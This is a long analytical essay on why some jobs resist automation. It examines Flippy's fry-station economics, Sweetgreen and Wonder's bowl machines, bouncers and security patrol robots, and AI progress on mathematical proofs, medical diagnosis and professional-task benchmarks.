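The best-documented attempt to automate the kitchen is Flippy, a robot arm made by the Californian company Miso Robotics. It was first used to flip burgers, but Miso soon moved it to the fryer. Miso Robotics' *1-A POS* (2026), a document filed for investors, explains that even the busiest restaurants may cook only modest numbers of burgers, while many serve fries with almost everything. Flipping burgers did not give the robot enough work to cover its cost.

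*Meet your new robot fry cooks* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a frying version of Flippy cooked 31,000 pounds of chicken tenders and Tater Tots at two baseball stadiums in 2019. The current third generation can fry and portion more than 40 menu items. Flippy's maker, Miso, had 14 robots in restaurants at the end of 2025, down from 17 two years earlier.

The decline came from customers who tried Flippy and did not expand. Miso removed its robots from three CaliBurger sites between September and December 2024, although one was a temporary showroom it had always planned to close. Jack in the Box and Miso ended a long pilot in November 2025, and the chain's only Flippy was removed. White Castle, a customer since 2022, announced plans to put Flippy in nearly a third of its roughly 350 restaurants, or about 115 robots. The 14 Flippy robots in use at the end of 2025 were split between White Castle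 and Insert Coin, a much newer customer.

Flippy can still do the frying. By March 2026 it had fried more than 5 million baskets in working restaurants, according to Fast Casual's *Miso Robotics' Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets* (2026). The harder question is whether the frying is worth what the robot costs.

### Does $5,000 a month pay for itself?

Miso's chief executive, Rich Hull, told Rogelberg that a restaurant pays about $5,000 a month for Flippy, which he called "less than you would pay the equivalent human". Whether it is less depends on how many hours of work the robot removes.

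| | At $15 an hour | At $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Labour that costs $5,000 a month | 333 hours | 250 hours |
| The same labour per day, in a 30-day month | 11.1 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Hours a month if payroll costs add 10 percent to wages | 303 | 227 |

A full-time employee works about 173 hours a month, so at a wage of $15 an hour, Flippy has to replace nearly two full-time workers. It can do that only if frying alone would otherwise take more than 11 hours of labor a day.

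If Miso had an average of 15 robots at work for four years, the 5 million baskets come to roughly 230 per robot per day. At a wage of $15 an hour, a robot would then have to save 2.9 minutes of labour on every basket to justify its fee. Fries take about three minutes to cook, but a cook can do something else for most of that time. If each basket needs one minute of a person's attention, the robot saves about 115 hours a month, worth $1,725 at $15 an hour or $2,300 at $20.

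On the same assumption, a restaurant would have to fry about 670 baskets a day to break even at a wage of $15 an hour, or 500 at $20. Some very busy restaurants may fry that many, especially if they stay open all night. Most of the figures in this estimate are assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of two or three for Flippy to pay for itself through labour savings alone at an average restaurant.

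To cut payroll, a machine also has to save time in blocks long enough for a manager to take off the schedule. A restaurant can't send anyone home because it has ten free minutes in every hour, particularly late in the evening, when it may have only two people on duty. The free time still has some value if the worker uses it to clean or serve customers faster.

Miso estimates that one Flippy could improve a restaurant's margin by more than $100,000 a year, depending on sales, through lower spending on labour and oil, less wasted food and faster service. Employers also save the cost of replacing people who leave, which Rogelberg puts at more than $2,700 per hourly worker. Staff turnover in quick-service restaurants exceeds 130 percent a year, according to *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026), an announcement by another robot company. At those rates, avoiding turnover in two positions saves about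 $585 a month, or 39 hours of labour at $15 an hour. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it at a restaurant with average demand.

The fee may also be too low to cover Miso's costs. Miso Robotics' *Form C-AR* (2026) reports revenue of $514,798 for 2025 and a cost of goods sold of $1,426,907. For 14 robots, that averages about $3,100 in revenue and $8,500 in costs per robot each month. These averages are rough because the number of robots changed during the year and some of the costs may not recur. But if the cost stayed at $8,500 and a restaurant paid that much, it would need to save 566 hours of labor a month at $15 an hour.

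### Sweetgreen, Wonder and the bowl machine

The salad chain Sweetgreen was more ambitious and automated the assembly of whole meals with the Infinite Kitchen, a system from the robotics start-up Spyce. In November 2025 Sweetgreen agreed to sell Spyce for $186.4 million to Wonder, a company that cooks food from many restaurant brands in shared kitchens. Sweetgreen said it wanted to focus on profitability.

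Sweetgreen signed an agreement to keep installing Infinite Kitchens, according to The Robot Report, so the sale does not prove that the machine had failed. PYMNTS's *Wonder's Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* reports that about half of the roughly 15 restaurants Sweetgreen planned to open in 2026 would have one. Wonder's founder, Marc Lore, said in an interview that the machine was running in 32 Sweetgreen restaurants by June 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Marc Lore's robots make 500 burrito bowls an hour*).

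The machine needs no robot hand because dispensers drop the ingredients into each bowl as it sits on a turntable. For a complicated recipe, the bowl can go through the line more than once. People still have to prepare the ingredients. In an earlier version described by Restaurant Business, employees loaded the machine with freshly chopped vegetables and dressings made on site. Bowls suit this method because the ingredients can land in any position as long as the portions are right, whereas a burger has to stay stacked and a burrito has to be folded.

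Wonder's own version, the Infinite Makeline, opened at one site in Manhattan in September 2026. Fast Casual's *Wonder debuts automated bowl-assembly system, plans Northeast and Texas expansion* (2026) gives the company's figures: up to 500 bowls an hour from 68 ingredients, an average of less than three minutes from order to finished bowl, and 99.99 percent uptime. Staff finish each order. Wonder expects to install the system at tens of locations in 2027.

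Lore guessed that one person could make 30 to 45 bowls an hour, which would make the machine 11 to 17 times as fast. That speed matters only when customers order bowls at close to the machine's rate. A restaurant that sells 100 bowls a day would save two to three hours of assembly, while one that sells 600 would save 13 to 20.

Wonder tries to create that demand by combining restaurants. The Manhattan machine makes bowls for six brands, so no single brand has to be popular enough to justify the machine. Lore says that late at night three people can run all 26 of Wonder's brands, with one answering the phone, one finishing dishes and one handing food to drivers. This is a much larger saving than any robot could achieve at a single fry station, but it also depends on delivery orders and a purpose-built kitchen.

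It is still uncertain whether the bowl machine makes money. *Marc Lore says Wonder is gearing up for an IPO* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Wonder raised more than $650 million in 2026 at a $9 billion valuation, but expects an adjusted loss of about $618 million this year and no positive cash flow until 2030. Wonder also has 135 food halls and owns the delivery service Grubhub, so its losses are weak evidence of whether the machine is profitable. Lore says that spending on robots and ingredients lowers profits now but will pay off later.

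### Chipotle and Kernel

Chipotle has tested robots on several tasks. In 2022 it tried a robotic arm from Miso for frying tortilla chips. In 2024 it put a machine that cuts, cores and peels avocados in one Californian restaurant and an automated line for bowls and salads in another. Workers on the automated line still made the burritos and tacos by hand.

The equipment Chipotle is now installing on a large scale is more conventional. More than 1,700 restaurants have a high-efficiency package that simplifies morning preparation and grilling, according to *From AI to catering* (Cansler, 2026). More than 500 are testing software that predicts demand and shows the crew how much food to make and when. Both make workers more productive, but workers still handle the food.

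Kernel, a vegan restaurant in Manhattan, built its kitchen around an industrial robot arm. It closed within a year of opening and became Counter Service, a sandwich shop that relies more on people. A restaurant can also fail because of its menu, location or rent, so Kernel is weak evidence about robots. Its closure does suggest that designing a kitchen around a machine is not enough to keep a restaurant open if it has too few customers.

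### Weighing the explanations

No single explanation fits all of these cases. Technical limits explain why nobody sells a machine that can do a whole shift's work. But robots can already fry, and the economics of the fry station better explain why so few restaurants use them.

Low wages make it harder for a robot to break even. Fast-food cooks earned a median of $30,890 in May 2025, according to the career guide *Cooks, Fast Food*, which is about $14.85 an hour for full-time work. But low wages don't seem to be the only obstacle. California set a $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers in April 2024, and Miso cites the increase as a reason to expect growth in demand for Flippy, yet it ended 2025 with fewer robots than it had two years earlier. This is weak evidence, because Miso operates in several states and was redesigning Flippy at the time, but it is consistent with the estimate above,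 in which a robot at an average site doesn't break even at $20 an hour either.

Maintenance adds a cost that a wage comparison leaves out. Miso Robotics (2025) claimed 99 percent uptime for Flippy in a press release that also announced a partnership with an outside firm to service its robots. For a restaurant open 16 hours a day, 99 percent uptime means almost five hours a month without the robot. If those hours fall at lunchtime, someone has to take over the fryer, so the restaurant must still train people to fry. Technicians also have to travel, because Miso's few robots are spread across seven states.

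Lack of space is probably also a problem, though a smaller one. Nearly half of fast-food cooks told O*NET that they work almost close enough to touch other people, and a large machine gets in everyone's way. Miso says the new Flippy is half the size of the old one and 70 percent quicker to install, which suggests that earlier customers had trouble fitting the old one in. But 70 percent of cooks said they never work in cramped or awkward positions, so lack of space can't be the main obstacle everywhere.

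Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, told Rogelberg that restaurants need to redesign the whole system around what robots do well, rather than add one robot for one task. A fast-food kitchen is already a controlled environment, but its owners arranged it for people, with stations close together so that one worker can cover several. Flippy automates one station and leaves that arrangement unchanged. Wonder also changes the menu, the kitchen and the delivery system, so it can remove enough tasks to schedule fewer workers.

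A rough figure from Sweetgreen supports Agrawal's argument. AIplusInfo's *Food Robotics* estimates that the chain's automated restaurants save about 7 percent of sales in labour. That would be $140,000 a year for a restaurant with $2 million in annual sales, more than twice Flippy's yearly fee. This is a secondary source, and the figure leaves out the cost of the Infinite Kitchen, so it doesn't prove that the machine is profitable.

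Redesign works best in a new restaurant. An existing one has to close while builders replace its kitchen, and it may have to drop dishes that the machine can't make. Even Wonder plans to start with bowls. It told Food On Demand that it wants to extend automation to fryers, ovens, woks and drinks, which would all need further development.

### The makers' reply

Hull argues that Flippy's past is weak evidence about its future. In his view, the first two generations of a new technology are experiments and the third is usually the one that spreads. Miso attributes its lower revenue in 2024 partly to a pause in installations while it designed the new model. Hull also says an arm that cost $80,000 to produce five years ago now costs 80 percent less.

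Early results give this some support. Miso's revenue grew by 34 percent in 2025, and it signed three new customers in the second half of the year or shortly before it. But 2024 was a weak year, and revenue in 2025 was only about 5 percent higher than in 2023. An arm that costs $16,000 to make is also cheap next to a fee of $60,000 a year, so most of Miso's spending must go on other things, such as the rest of the equipment, installation and support. Those costs may fall more slowly. The clearest sign that Hull is right would be more robot orders from existing customers such as White Castle, which said it would order more.

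A robot that could move between stations would spend less time idle. In June 2026, Robot.com began selling a wheeled humanoid called R-noid, partly as a restaurant assistant, and the company says it can do 19 tasks. The only working installation described in any detail in the launch announcement is at a golf course, where the robot packs orders. If such a machine could fry at noon and restock at three, it would save far more hours of labor than Flippy for the same rent. But it would need dexterity that engineers have so far struggled to give robots, and it would have to be reliable enough to work unsupervised.

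### Employment in fast food

Automation has not yet reduced the total number of fast-food jobs. Rogelberg reports that quick-service and fast-casual restaurants have about 79,000 more jobs than before the pandemic, an increase of 2 percent. Employment in full-service restaurants, which use fewer kiosks, is still 3.7 percent below its pre-pandemic level. The difference probably has more to do with where people choose to eat than with technology.

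The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 670,000 fast-food cooks in 2023 and, separately, about 3.7 million fast-food and counter workers, many of whom also prepare food. It projected that the number of cooks would fall by more than a tenth from 2023 to 2033 while the number of counter workers kept growing. A fall in the number of cooks alone would be weak evidence that robots had taken over the cooking, because a restaurant that asks everyone to cook, serve and clean may no longer employ anyone whose main job is to cook.

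## What does a bouncer do that a machine cannot?

A machine can check a customer's age at a nightclub door, but no firm sells one that can walk an unwilling customer to the exit. Much of a bouncer's other work relies on being able to remove people, even on nights when nobody has to be removed. A restaurant that wants to automate its fryer has a different problem. The robot Flippy can already fry, so the restaurant only has to decide whether it saves enough labour.

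### A night on the door

The most detailed evidence comes from British sociologists who worked alongside bouncers. *Bouncers* (Hobbs, Hadfield and colleagues, 2003) combines participant observation with interviews across the country's night-time economy. In *Hard Men, Shop Boys and Others*, Monaghan (2000) describes working as a door supervisor, the official British name for a bouncer, at five pubs and clubs in the south-west. He met more than 60 colleagues but is reluctant to generalize from one area.

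Bouncers first decide who may come in. Crime Doctor, an American security consultant's website, lists the checks: legal age, obvious drunkenness, weapons, dress code and known troublemakers. Bouncers also control the queue, keep fire exits usable and call the police when they must report a crime.

Inside, the work is less predictable. In one incident Monaghan recorded, a man standing on a table ignored a bouncer who asked him to get down. When she asked again, he went for her throat. In another, a drunk customer turned aggressive at closing time, and a fairly new doorman held him at arm's length and took him out to the street.

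Sources disagree about how much of this work depends on force. The same consultant writes on another page that the best bouncers don't throw anyone out, because "they talk to people". Monaghan found that his colleagues valued diplomacy but ranked it below the ability and willingness to fight. Both can be right, since a polite request to leave is more persuasive when the customer can see that the bouncer is able and willing to remove him by force.

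A bouncer can also cause the trouble the club pays him to prevent. One doorman told Monaghan about a head doorman who picked fights and had at least five people thrown out every night. After the agency sacked the head doorman, the team hardly ever had to throw anybody out. This is one man's memory of a colleague he disliked, but the agency did lose its contract with the club, and twelve doormen lost their jobs as a result.

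### Five demands and what stands in the way

| Demand | Example | What machines can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Checking a birth date, spotting a fight before it starts | Read documents, detect metal, record everything | Technical, for judging intent |
| Physical action | Taking a struggling person downstairs | Very little | Technical |
| Social judgement | Refusing a customer without starting an argument | Hold a conversation | Partly technical, partly whether customers accept it |
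| Legal authority | Using reasonable force and answering for it | Record evidence | Legal |
| Deterrence | Standing where everyone can see you | Remind people that someone may be watching | Whether customers take the machine seriously |

A scanner can read a birth date, and a metal detector can find a knife that a bouncer would miss, but intent is harder for a machine to judge because the same behaviour can mean different things. A customer who sways may be drunk, ill or disabled. The head doorman who picked fights once pushed a disabled regular down the stairs for looking at him "the wrong way", although other staff knew the man was harmless and a kind of mascot for the local rugby team. A camera could have recorded the look, but software would have needed to know what those staff knew about the man to interpret it.

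Physical action is the clearest technical obstacle. In Britain, the Security Industry Authority, which licenses door staff, requires rooms used for physical intervention training to have at least three stairs, so that trainees can practise escorting someone up and down. A robot would have to do this with a heavy person who is fighting back, without crushing or dropping them. Walking humanoid robots are still dangerous to stand near, and wrestling with one would be more dangerous.

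Experienced people misjudge force too. One doorman told Monaghan he had broken eight of a man's ribs with a punch. The man fell back against a stone wall and ended up in intensive care. The doorman has been very reluctant to use his right hand since.

Machines have improved most at conversation. A language model can answer an angry customer patiently, but that only helps if the customer cares what it says. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* describes a patrol robot in Tempe, Arizona, that ordered an onlooker to leave the premises. The onlooker outwitted it, and the video ended up on a television comedy show. Adam Pioth, who posted the video and often visited the robots, says they later stopped shouting that he was trespassing and would instead stop, look at him and then roll on very slowly.

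Better engineering would not remove the legal obstacle. Bouncers enforce a club's private rules, but a court may later have to decide whether the force they used was reasonable. The court can question a bouncer about what he saw and punish him if he acted unlawfully. If a robot injured somebody, the court would have to divide responsibility among the club, the manufacturer and whoever was supervising the machine. Clubs already worry about liability for the people they hire, and IFPO (2024) warns that a club may be liable in a lawsuit if it fails to check a bouncer's background.

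Human bouncers can avoid accountability, however. A doorman told Monaghan that he and a colleague had hit a customer's head against the wall as they dragged him downstairs. A camera recorded it, so they told the manager they had been going too fast to turn him properly, and then they hit him again outside. A robot that recorded all its actions might be easier to investigate. Lawmakers could also require a human operator to approve any use of force, so that a person would be accountable for it.

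Deterrence depends on what customers believe about the person in front of them. Monaghan quotes research by Hobbs and others, which found that venues trying to save money "tend to employ large doormen, not large door teams". A large doorman therefore lets a club employ fewer people, much as a machine might. One enormous head doorman reportedly earned about £15 an hour in 1999, when some supermarket guards were rumoured to earn £3.60.

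Bouncers don't rely only on size to control customers. Monaghan gives the weights of four women in his study, all under 140 pounds, and he found that doorwomen were often very effective with female customers. *Connecting the gendered door* (Hobbs, O'Brien and Westmarland, 2007), a study of doorwomen in five British cities, links their methods of control to their cultural capital, meaning the knowledge and social skills they bring to the job.

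Cameras deter people differently, by making later punishment more likely. This worked on one of Monaghan's colleagues, who wanted to hit some customers but held back because the manager was watching. It probably works less well on a customer who is too drunk to think about the consequences.

### Seven days of training

Before Britain had national licensing, local authorities decided what training bouncers needed. *'Be Nice'* (Lister, Hadfield and colleagues, 2001) reported on a survey of these courses, some of which the researchers had taken. Courses lasted from five hours to five days, and most took twelve hours. They covered fire safety, first aid and the law, usually in a classroom and often without a final test. Most did not teach bouncers how to restrain a customer, because the public bodies that steered the training did not want to appear to approve of force. Bouncers saw the courses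 as a chore that did not raise their pay.

A new door supervisor now needs much more training. The Security Industry Authority's *Changes to the delivery of SIA licence-linked training* sets out a course of 52 hours over seven days, or 44 hours over six days with some private study. Applicants need a first-aid qualification before they start the course, according to the authority's *Check what training you need to get an SIA licence*. Since April 2025, door supervisors have also had to take a refresher course to renew their licence. According to NPSA, a British government security body, the syllabus includes citizen's arrest, terrorist threats and the protection of vulnerable people.

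The usual course is therefore more than four times as long as it was in 2001, although the drunkenness and fighting that bouncers deal with have changed little. The extra hours reflect what regulators want bouncers to know and don't show that the job has become harder to automate.

Even seven days of training leaves out much of what clubs look for. In *The Understated Art of Behavioural Analysis*, Kill describes refusing someone at the door as a skill that staff have developed over decades. Kill runs a trade body for nightlife businesses, so this description is probably somewhat flattering. But Monaghan's colleagues also judged each other by things that no short course can teach or provide, such as local reputation, calm under threat, years of weight training or martial arts, and size.

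Door work doesn't fit neatly among Feng and Graetz's innate-ability tasks, because nearly every adult can see that a stranger is angry, but far fewer can safely put that stranger out on the street. Clubs mostly deal with this by hiring people who already have the right body and temperament. Many bouncers treat the job as a sideline. Monaghan worked with a tax inspector, a trainee accountant and an aircraft engineer.

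### Bouncers and night watchmen

American occupational statistics have no separate category for bouncers. Herzing University's list of job titles puts them under "Security guards", with bank guards, bodyguards and private watchmen. The international classification has a similar group that includes doorkeepers and museum guards, according to the Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Unit Group 5414 Security Guards*. MyMajors' *Bouncer Career* gives bouncers the standard description of a security guard but warns that it may not apply to them.

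The warning is justified, because a shift at a club door has little in common with a night watchman's.

| | Nightclub door | Night watchman |
|---|---|---|
| People | A crowd, many of them drunk | Few or none |
| Colleagues | Usually a team | Often alone for eight hours |
| Main work | Refusing, calming and removing people | Walking a route, checking doors and windows |
| When something goes wrong | Step in at once | Investigate, or call the police or fire brigade |
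| Useful machines | ID scanner, metal detector | Alarms, cameras, patrol robot |

Technology has long been part of the watchman's job. The career guide Vault notes that guards on patrol have carried watch clocks, which record when they reach each checkpoint. A route with fixed checkpoints is close to a routine task, and a sensor on each door can make many of the visits unnecessary.

Averages for the whole occupation hide this difference. Suppose that 95 of every 100 guards are watchmen and five are bouncers, and that machines could do 40 percent of the watchmen's work but only 5 percent of the bouncers'. The average would be about 38 percent, which greatly overstates how much of the bouncers' work machines could do. Total employment figures can hide the difference too, because the total might hardly change if clubs hired more bouncers while offices replaced watchmen with cameras.

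The statistics don't separate door supervisors from security guards, but in Britain the SIA issues a different licence for each. Monaghan's colleagues also insisted on the distinction. An agency once sent men from a firm that supplied supermarket guards to help at a club where a rival team might return for a fight. The regular doormen called them "Shop Boys", and more experienced doormen replaced them two days later.

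### Robots on patrol

Stationary devices such as cameras, alarms and electronic door locks already do a great deal of security work. Patrol robots are a more direct attempt to replace a guard. The best-known trial was in New York, where the city announced in April 2023 that a robot would spend seven months in the Times Square subway station, at first with a human partner (Fortune, 2023). The robot, Knightscope's 400-pound K5, began work that autumn.

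The K5 robot patrolled for two months and then went into storage while the city was still paying for it (Sommerfeldt, in *NYPD 'robocop' no longer patrolling following end of pilot program*). Mayor Eric Adams had praised its price of $9 an hour, but two police officers had to accompany it at all times, apparently to stop people from vandalizing it. 404 Media puts average police pay at about twice a security guard's $40,000 a year, so two officers would cost roughly $77 an hour in wages, more than eight times the robot's price. Adams said the escort was only for the trial, but the city never tested K5 without it.

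WABC's *NYPD security robot that patrolled Times Square subway station* (2024) notes that the robot also has no hands. A lawyer at the Legal Aid Society complained that the police could not explain what the robot did that the station's existing cameras didn't.

A Proof News investigation, published with 404 Media, found at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended.

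| Place | Robot's work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio airport | Checking badges, responding to door alarms | The airport declined a one-year lease after a month's test in 2024 |
| Dublin, Ohio | Patrolling a park | The city ended a two-year pilot in May 2026, after less than 10 months |
| Salem, Oregon | Deterring trespassers in a parking garage | A three-month pilot ended in April 2026 without further funding |

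All three robots did a watchman's work rather than a bouncer's. The Dublin robot identified no criminal incidents, but there may have been few to identify in a quiet park. In Salem, complaints about the garage fell sharply, but the police could not tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices caused the drop.

San Antonio's airport turned down a security robot mainly because it struggled to scan badges, communicate and find its way around. The lease would have cost $21,000 a year, an eighth of the cost of keeping one guard on duty around the clock, which takes about 4.2 full-time employees, or $168,000 a year at average pay.

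The count of 21 is probably too low, because reporters can find a city's contracts more easily than a private company's. Some customers are also buying. *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a large order for the robot maker Asylon in October. Knightscope (2026) estimates that it has won about $27 million in renewals, bookings and awards since May, from 109 contracts and awards.

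But earlier this year Knightscope bought a company that supplies human guards, so its total is weak evidence of demand for robots alone. Although Knightscope has every reason to promote robots, it has concluded that it also needs people. In September, Knightscope (2026) described the human roles that its security service keeps, from checking the first alert to "the Last Person on the Ground". Bosch (2026), in *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges*, reports that executives were still explaining the combination of robots and guards to analysts in November.

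### The hotel doorman

A hotel doorman's most visible task is opening a door, which automatic doors do well. In Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Technological Unemployment*, a reader suggests that the doorman's job may be the easiest to automate but the last that anyone does automate. Expensive hotels keep doormen because many guests enjoy the attention and because a person at the entrance signals that the hotel can afford one.

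Doormen also do less visible work. They find taxis, help with luggage, recognize returning guests and notice people who have no business in the lobby. A hotel that defined the job as opening the door would lose all of this when it replaced the doorman with a motor. Other staff or machines could take over some of these tasks, but the welcome is hard to separate from the person who gives it. Doormen are therefore hard to automate mostly because of what guests want, whereas a bouncer's employer also needs someone who can remove a customer by force.

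### Could customers stop wanting a person?

One objection is that tastes change. Customers have often given up human service once a machine was quicker, as with restaurant kiosks and driverless taxis in recent years.

Bank tellers are a more disputed case. The number of American cash machines quadrupled to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, so people who only wanted cash were evidently content to use a machine. Yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, and economists have used these figures to argue that automation need not destroy jobs. Readers of Slate Star Codex objected that tellers became a smaller share of the labour force, which grew much faster, and that most of the growth in teller numbers came before cash machines were widespread.

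In other jobs, customers have continued to want a person. Computers have long been stronger than the best chess players, but spectators still follow human tournaments. The difference seems to be whether customers want a result, such as cash or a ride home, or want to see a person do something. A hotel doorman provides some of each, so a change in fashion could eliminate the job without any advance in technology.

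Even a lasting preference for human workers may support far fewer jobs than exist now. Horses are a rough parallel. The United States had about 20 million in 1915, when many still did useful work, and 4.5 million in 1959. The number later rose to only about 9 million, because people like riding and owning them.

Bouncers depend much less on being liked. Clubs pay them to keep order, even though the customers they turn away would be happier if nobody were there. Even if tastes changed, clubs would still need a robot that could restrain a drunk adult without injuring anyone, and laws that allowed them to use it. Even then, an exclusive club might keep one person at the rope, for the same reason that a hotel keeps a doorman.

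## Why has some highly trained cognitive work been easier to automate?

Long training can be a sign that work will be easier to automate, because people in professions that take years to learn usually write down what they know, and much of their work consists of text, numbers and images. Mathematicians and doctors train for a decade or more, but AI systems now prove theorems that had gone unproved since the 1970s, and they outscore general physicians on difficult diagnostic cases. No machine can do the physical part of a bouncer's job, which takes about a week of training.

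### Machines that find their own rules

Autor, Levy and Murnane classified legal writing and medical diagnosis as non-routine, meaning that people can't fully state the rules they follow, so the work seemed hard to automate. Daniel Susskind's *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (2018) argues that unstated rules protect a task from automation only if a machine has to do it the way a person does.

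By 2018 machines were already doing some non-routine tasks. Economists argued that a system that learns from examples uncovers the unstated rules people follow, so these tasks were more routine than anyone had realized. That explanation left the two-axis model largely intact. Susskind replies that many systems work out rules that people don't use. One of his examples is a Stanford system that judges from a picture whether a patch of skin is cancerous, about as accurately as dermatologists do. It looks for patterns across 129,450 past cases, and there is no reason to expect those patterns to match a dermatologist's reasoning.

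His other main example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, a move that experts had long considered terrible. AlphaGo won the game, and people changed how they play. That version had studied 30 million moves by human experts, so it may have merely extended their methods. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from three days of games against itself and had no human games from which to uncover anyone's unstated rules.

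In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, an earlier version of the argument, Susskind (2017) separates a weak reading of the two-axis model from a strong one. The weak reading is that machines are better at routine tasks than at non-routine ones, and the strong reading is that they cannot do non-routine tasks at all. His examples refute only the strong reading, but most of the formal models in this literature depend on that reading. He also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who suggested in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. People are least able to explain how they do those tasks, so Ng's rule reverses the model's prediction. The rule now looks too cautious, because AI also does work that takes people hours.

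Susskind proposes replacing "routine" with "routinisable", meaning that someone can devise a routine that lets a machine do the task, whether or not it resembles what people do. This corrects the model's error but doesn't show in advance which tasks qualify. Some of his cases are also weaker evidence than AlphaGo. When the restaurant chains Chili's and Applebee's installed 100,000 ordering tablets, customers took over part of the waiter's work, so the machine didn't need a new way to do it.

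### Records, checks and copies

Four properties help explain which professional tasks could be reduced to a routine, and an engineer can look for all of them before building anything.

Machines can learn from written records. A medical student spends years on textbooks, published cases and exam questions with model answers, and a language model can train on much of the same material. Work that requires long study therefore tends to have plentiful training data. People learn to wipe a greasy pan with little study and without writing anything down, so that task produces little written training data.

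Work is easier to automate when its results take little effort to check. During training, engineers can let a system attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that pass. In use, the system can discard the attempts that fail. Suppose each attempt by a program has a 1 percent chance of producing a correct proof, and a checker rejects every wrong one. After 300 independent attempts, the program has a 95 percent chance of having found at least one correct proof. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to find that proof among nearly 300 wrong ones.

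Digital work also needs no new hardware. A contract or a scan is already a file, so nobody has to build a robot to handle it, and a failed attempt does no damage if someone checks it before use.

Finally, a trained system is cheap to copy, whereas each new American radiologist has to study for about 13 years after high school. If a company spends $100 million to develop a system that handles a billion requests, development adds 10 cents to the cost of each request. The bakery in Svanberg and colleagues' example could not afford its own inspection system because it had only five bakers to spread the cost over.

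| Task | Records to learn from | Can someone check the result cheaply? | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Centuries of published proofs | Yes, with proof-checking software | No |
| Diagnosing from a case file | Published cases, hospital records | Often only later, as the illness develops | No, but someone has to examine the patient |
| Drafting a contract | Millions of earlier contracts | Partly, since a flaw may emerge years later | No |
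| Wrapping a burger | Few recordings of touch and movement | Yes, at a glance | Yes |
| Removing a violent customer | Some video | Yes, but a failed attempt can injure someone | Yes |

Higher pay also gives firms a reason to automate trained work first. In Feng and Graetz's model, if two machines are equally hard to build, the one that replaces workers with more expensive training saves more money.

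### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics has all four properties, and AI has advanced furthest there. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

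The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. Both start from the same products, one for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. A 20-by-20 grid gives about 2.4 quintillion products, but a shortcut taught in introductory courses computes the determinant with a few thousand multiplications. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

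Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Checking also made it practical to use large teams of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People had already proved it in the 1990s, so the agents' task was to translate and complete a known argument. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, was new. A start-up's system found it on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

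AI has not made mathematicians redundant, partly because proving stated theorems is only one of their tasks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major problems, but object to companies treating these problems as a benchmark, because solutions are only a proxy for understanding. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it helps anyone understand the subject or whether the theorem was worth proving.

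### Diagnosing simulated patients

A diagnosis is harder to check than a proof, but doctors have published many cases in which the answer is known. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the company's study in *Science*, which used 304 of the most difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system, MAI-DxO, has to gather the details of each case gradually by questioning a simulated patient and ordering tests, as a doctor would. Several AI agents play a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and argue over them before the system gives its final answer.

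Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of test cases. General physicians correctly diagnosed 22 percent without references and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches, the journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On more typical cases from American emergency-department records, the tool was correct 80 percent of the time and physicians 47 percent.

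The system beat generalists on difficult cases, but the comparison favors the system because hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams, and the study tested neither. The result on emergency cases is more informative about ordinary practice.

Microsoft's panel of agents also accounts for only part of the improvement. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), reports that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and that the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Because trained models can be copied at little cost, any hospital software company can rent models like these and would not need to repeat most of the work.

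The simulation also left out the physical side of medicine. MAI-DxO received test results on request, but with a real patient someone has to draw the blood or feel the abdomen. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

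### Tests built from paid work

Most professional work cannot be verified with a proof checker or against a confirmed diagnosis, so several groups have built tests from tasks that people do for pay. The best scores on these tests range from 16 percent to above 75 percent.

| Test | Work | Meaning of the score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting | Performance on the test's own criteria | 75.5% |
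| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI's own research, planning and graphics | Average share of quality criteria met | 65% (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects in 23 fields | Share of projects a reasonable client would accept | 16.1% (July 2026) |

The APEX result is from *APEX Benchmarks* by Mercor, which has a commercial interest in the field because it sells expert-made training data and tests to AI companies. The APEX tasks use office software and mostly involve documents and spreadsheets, which suit language models.

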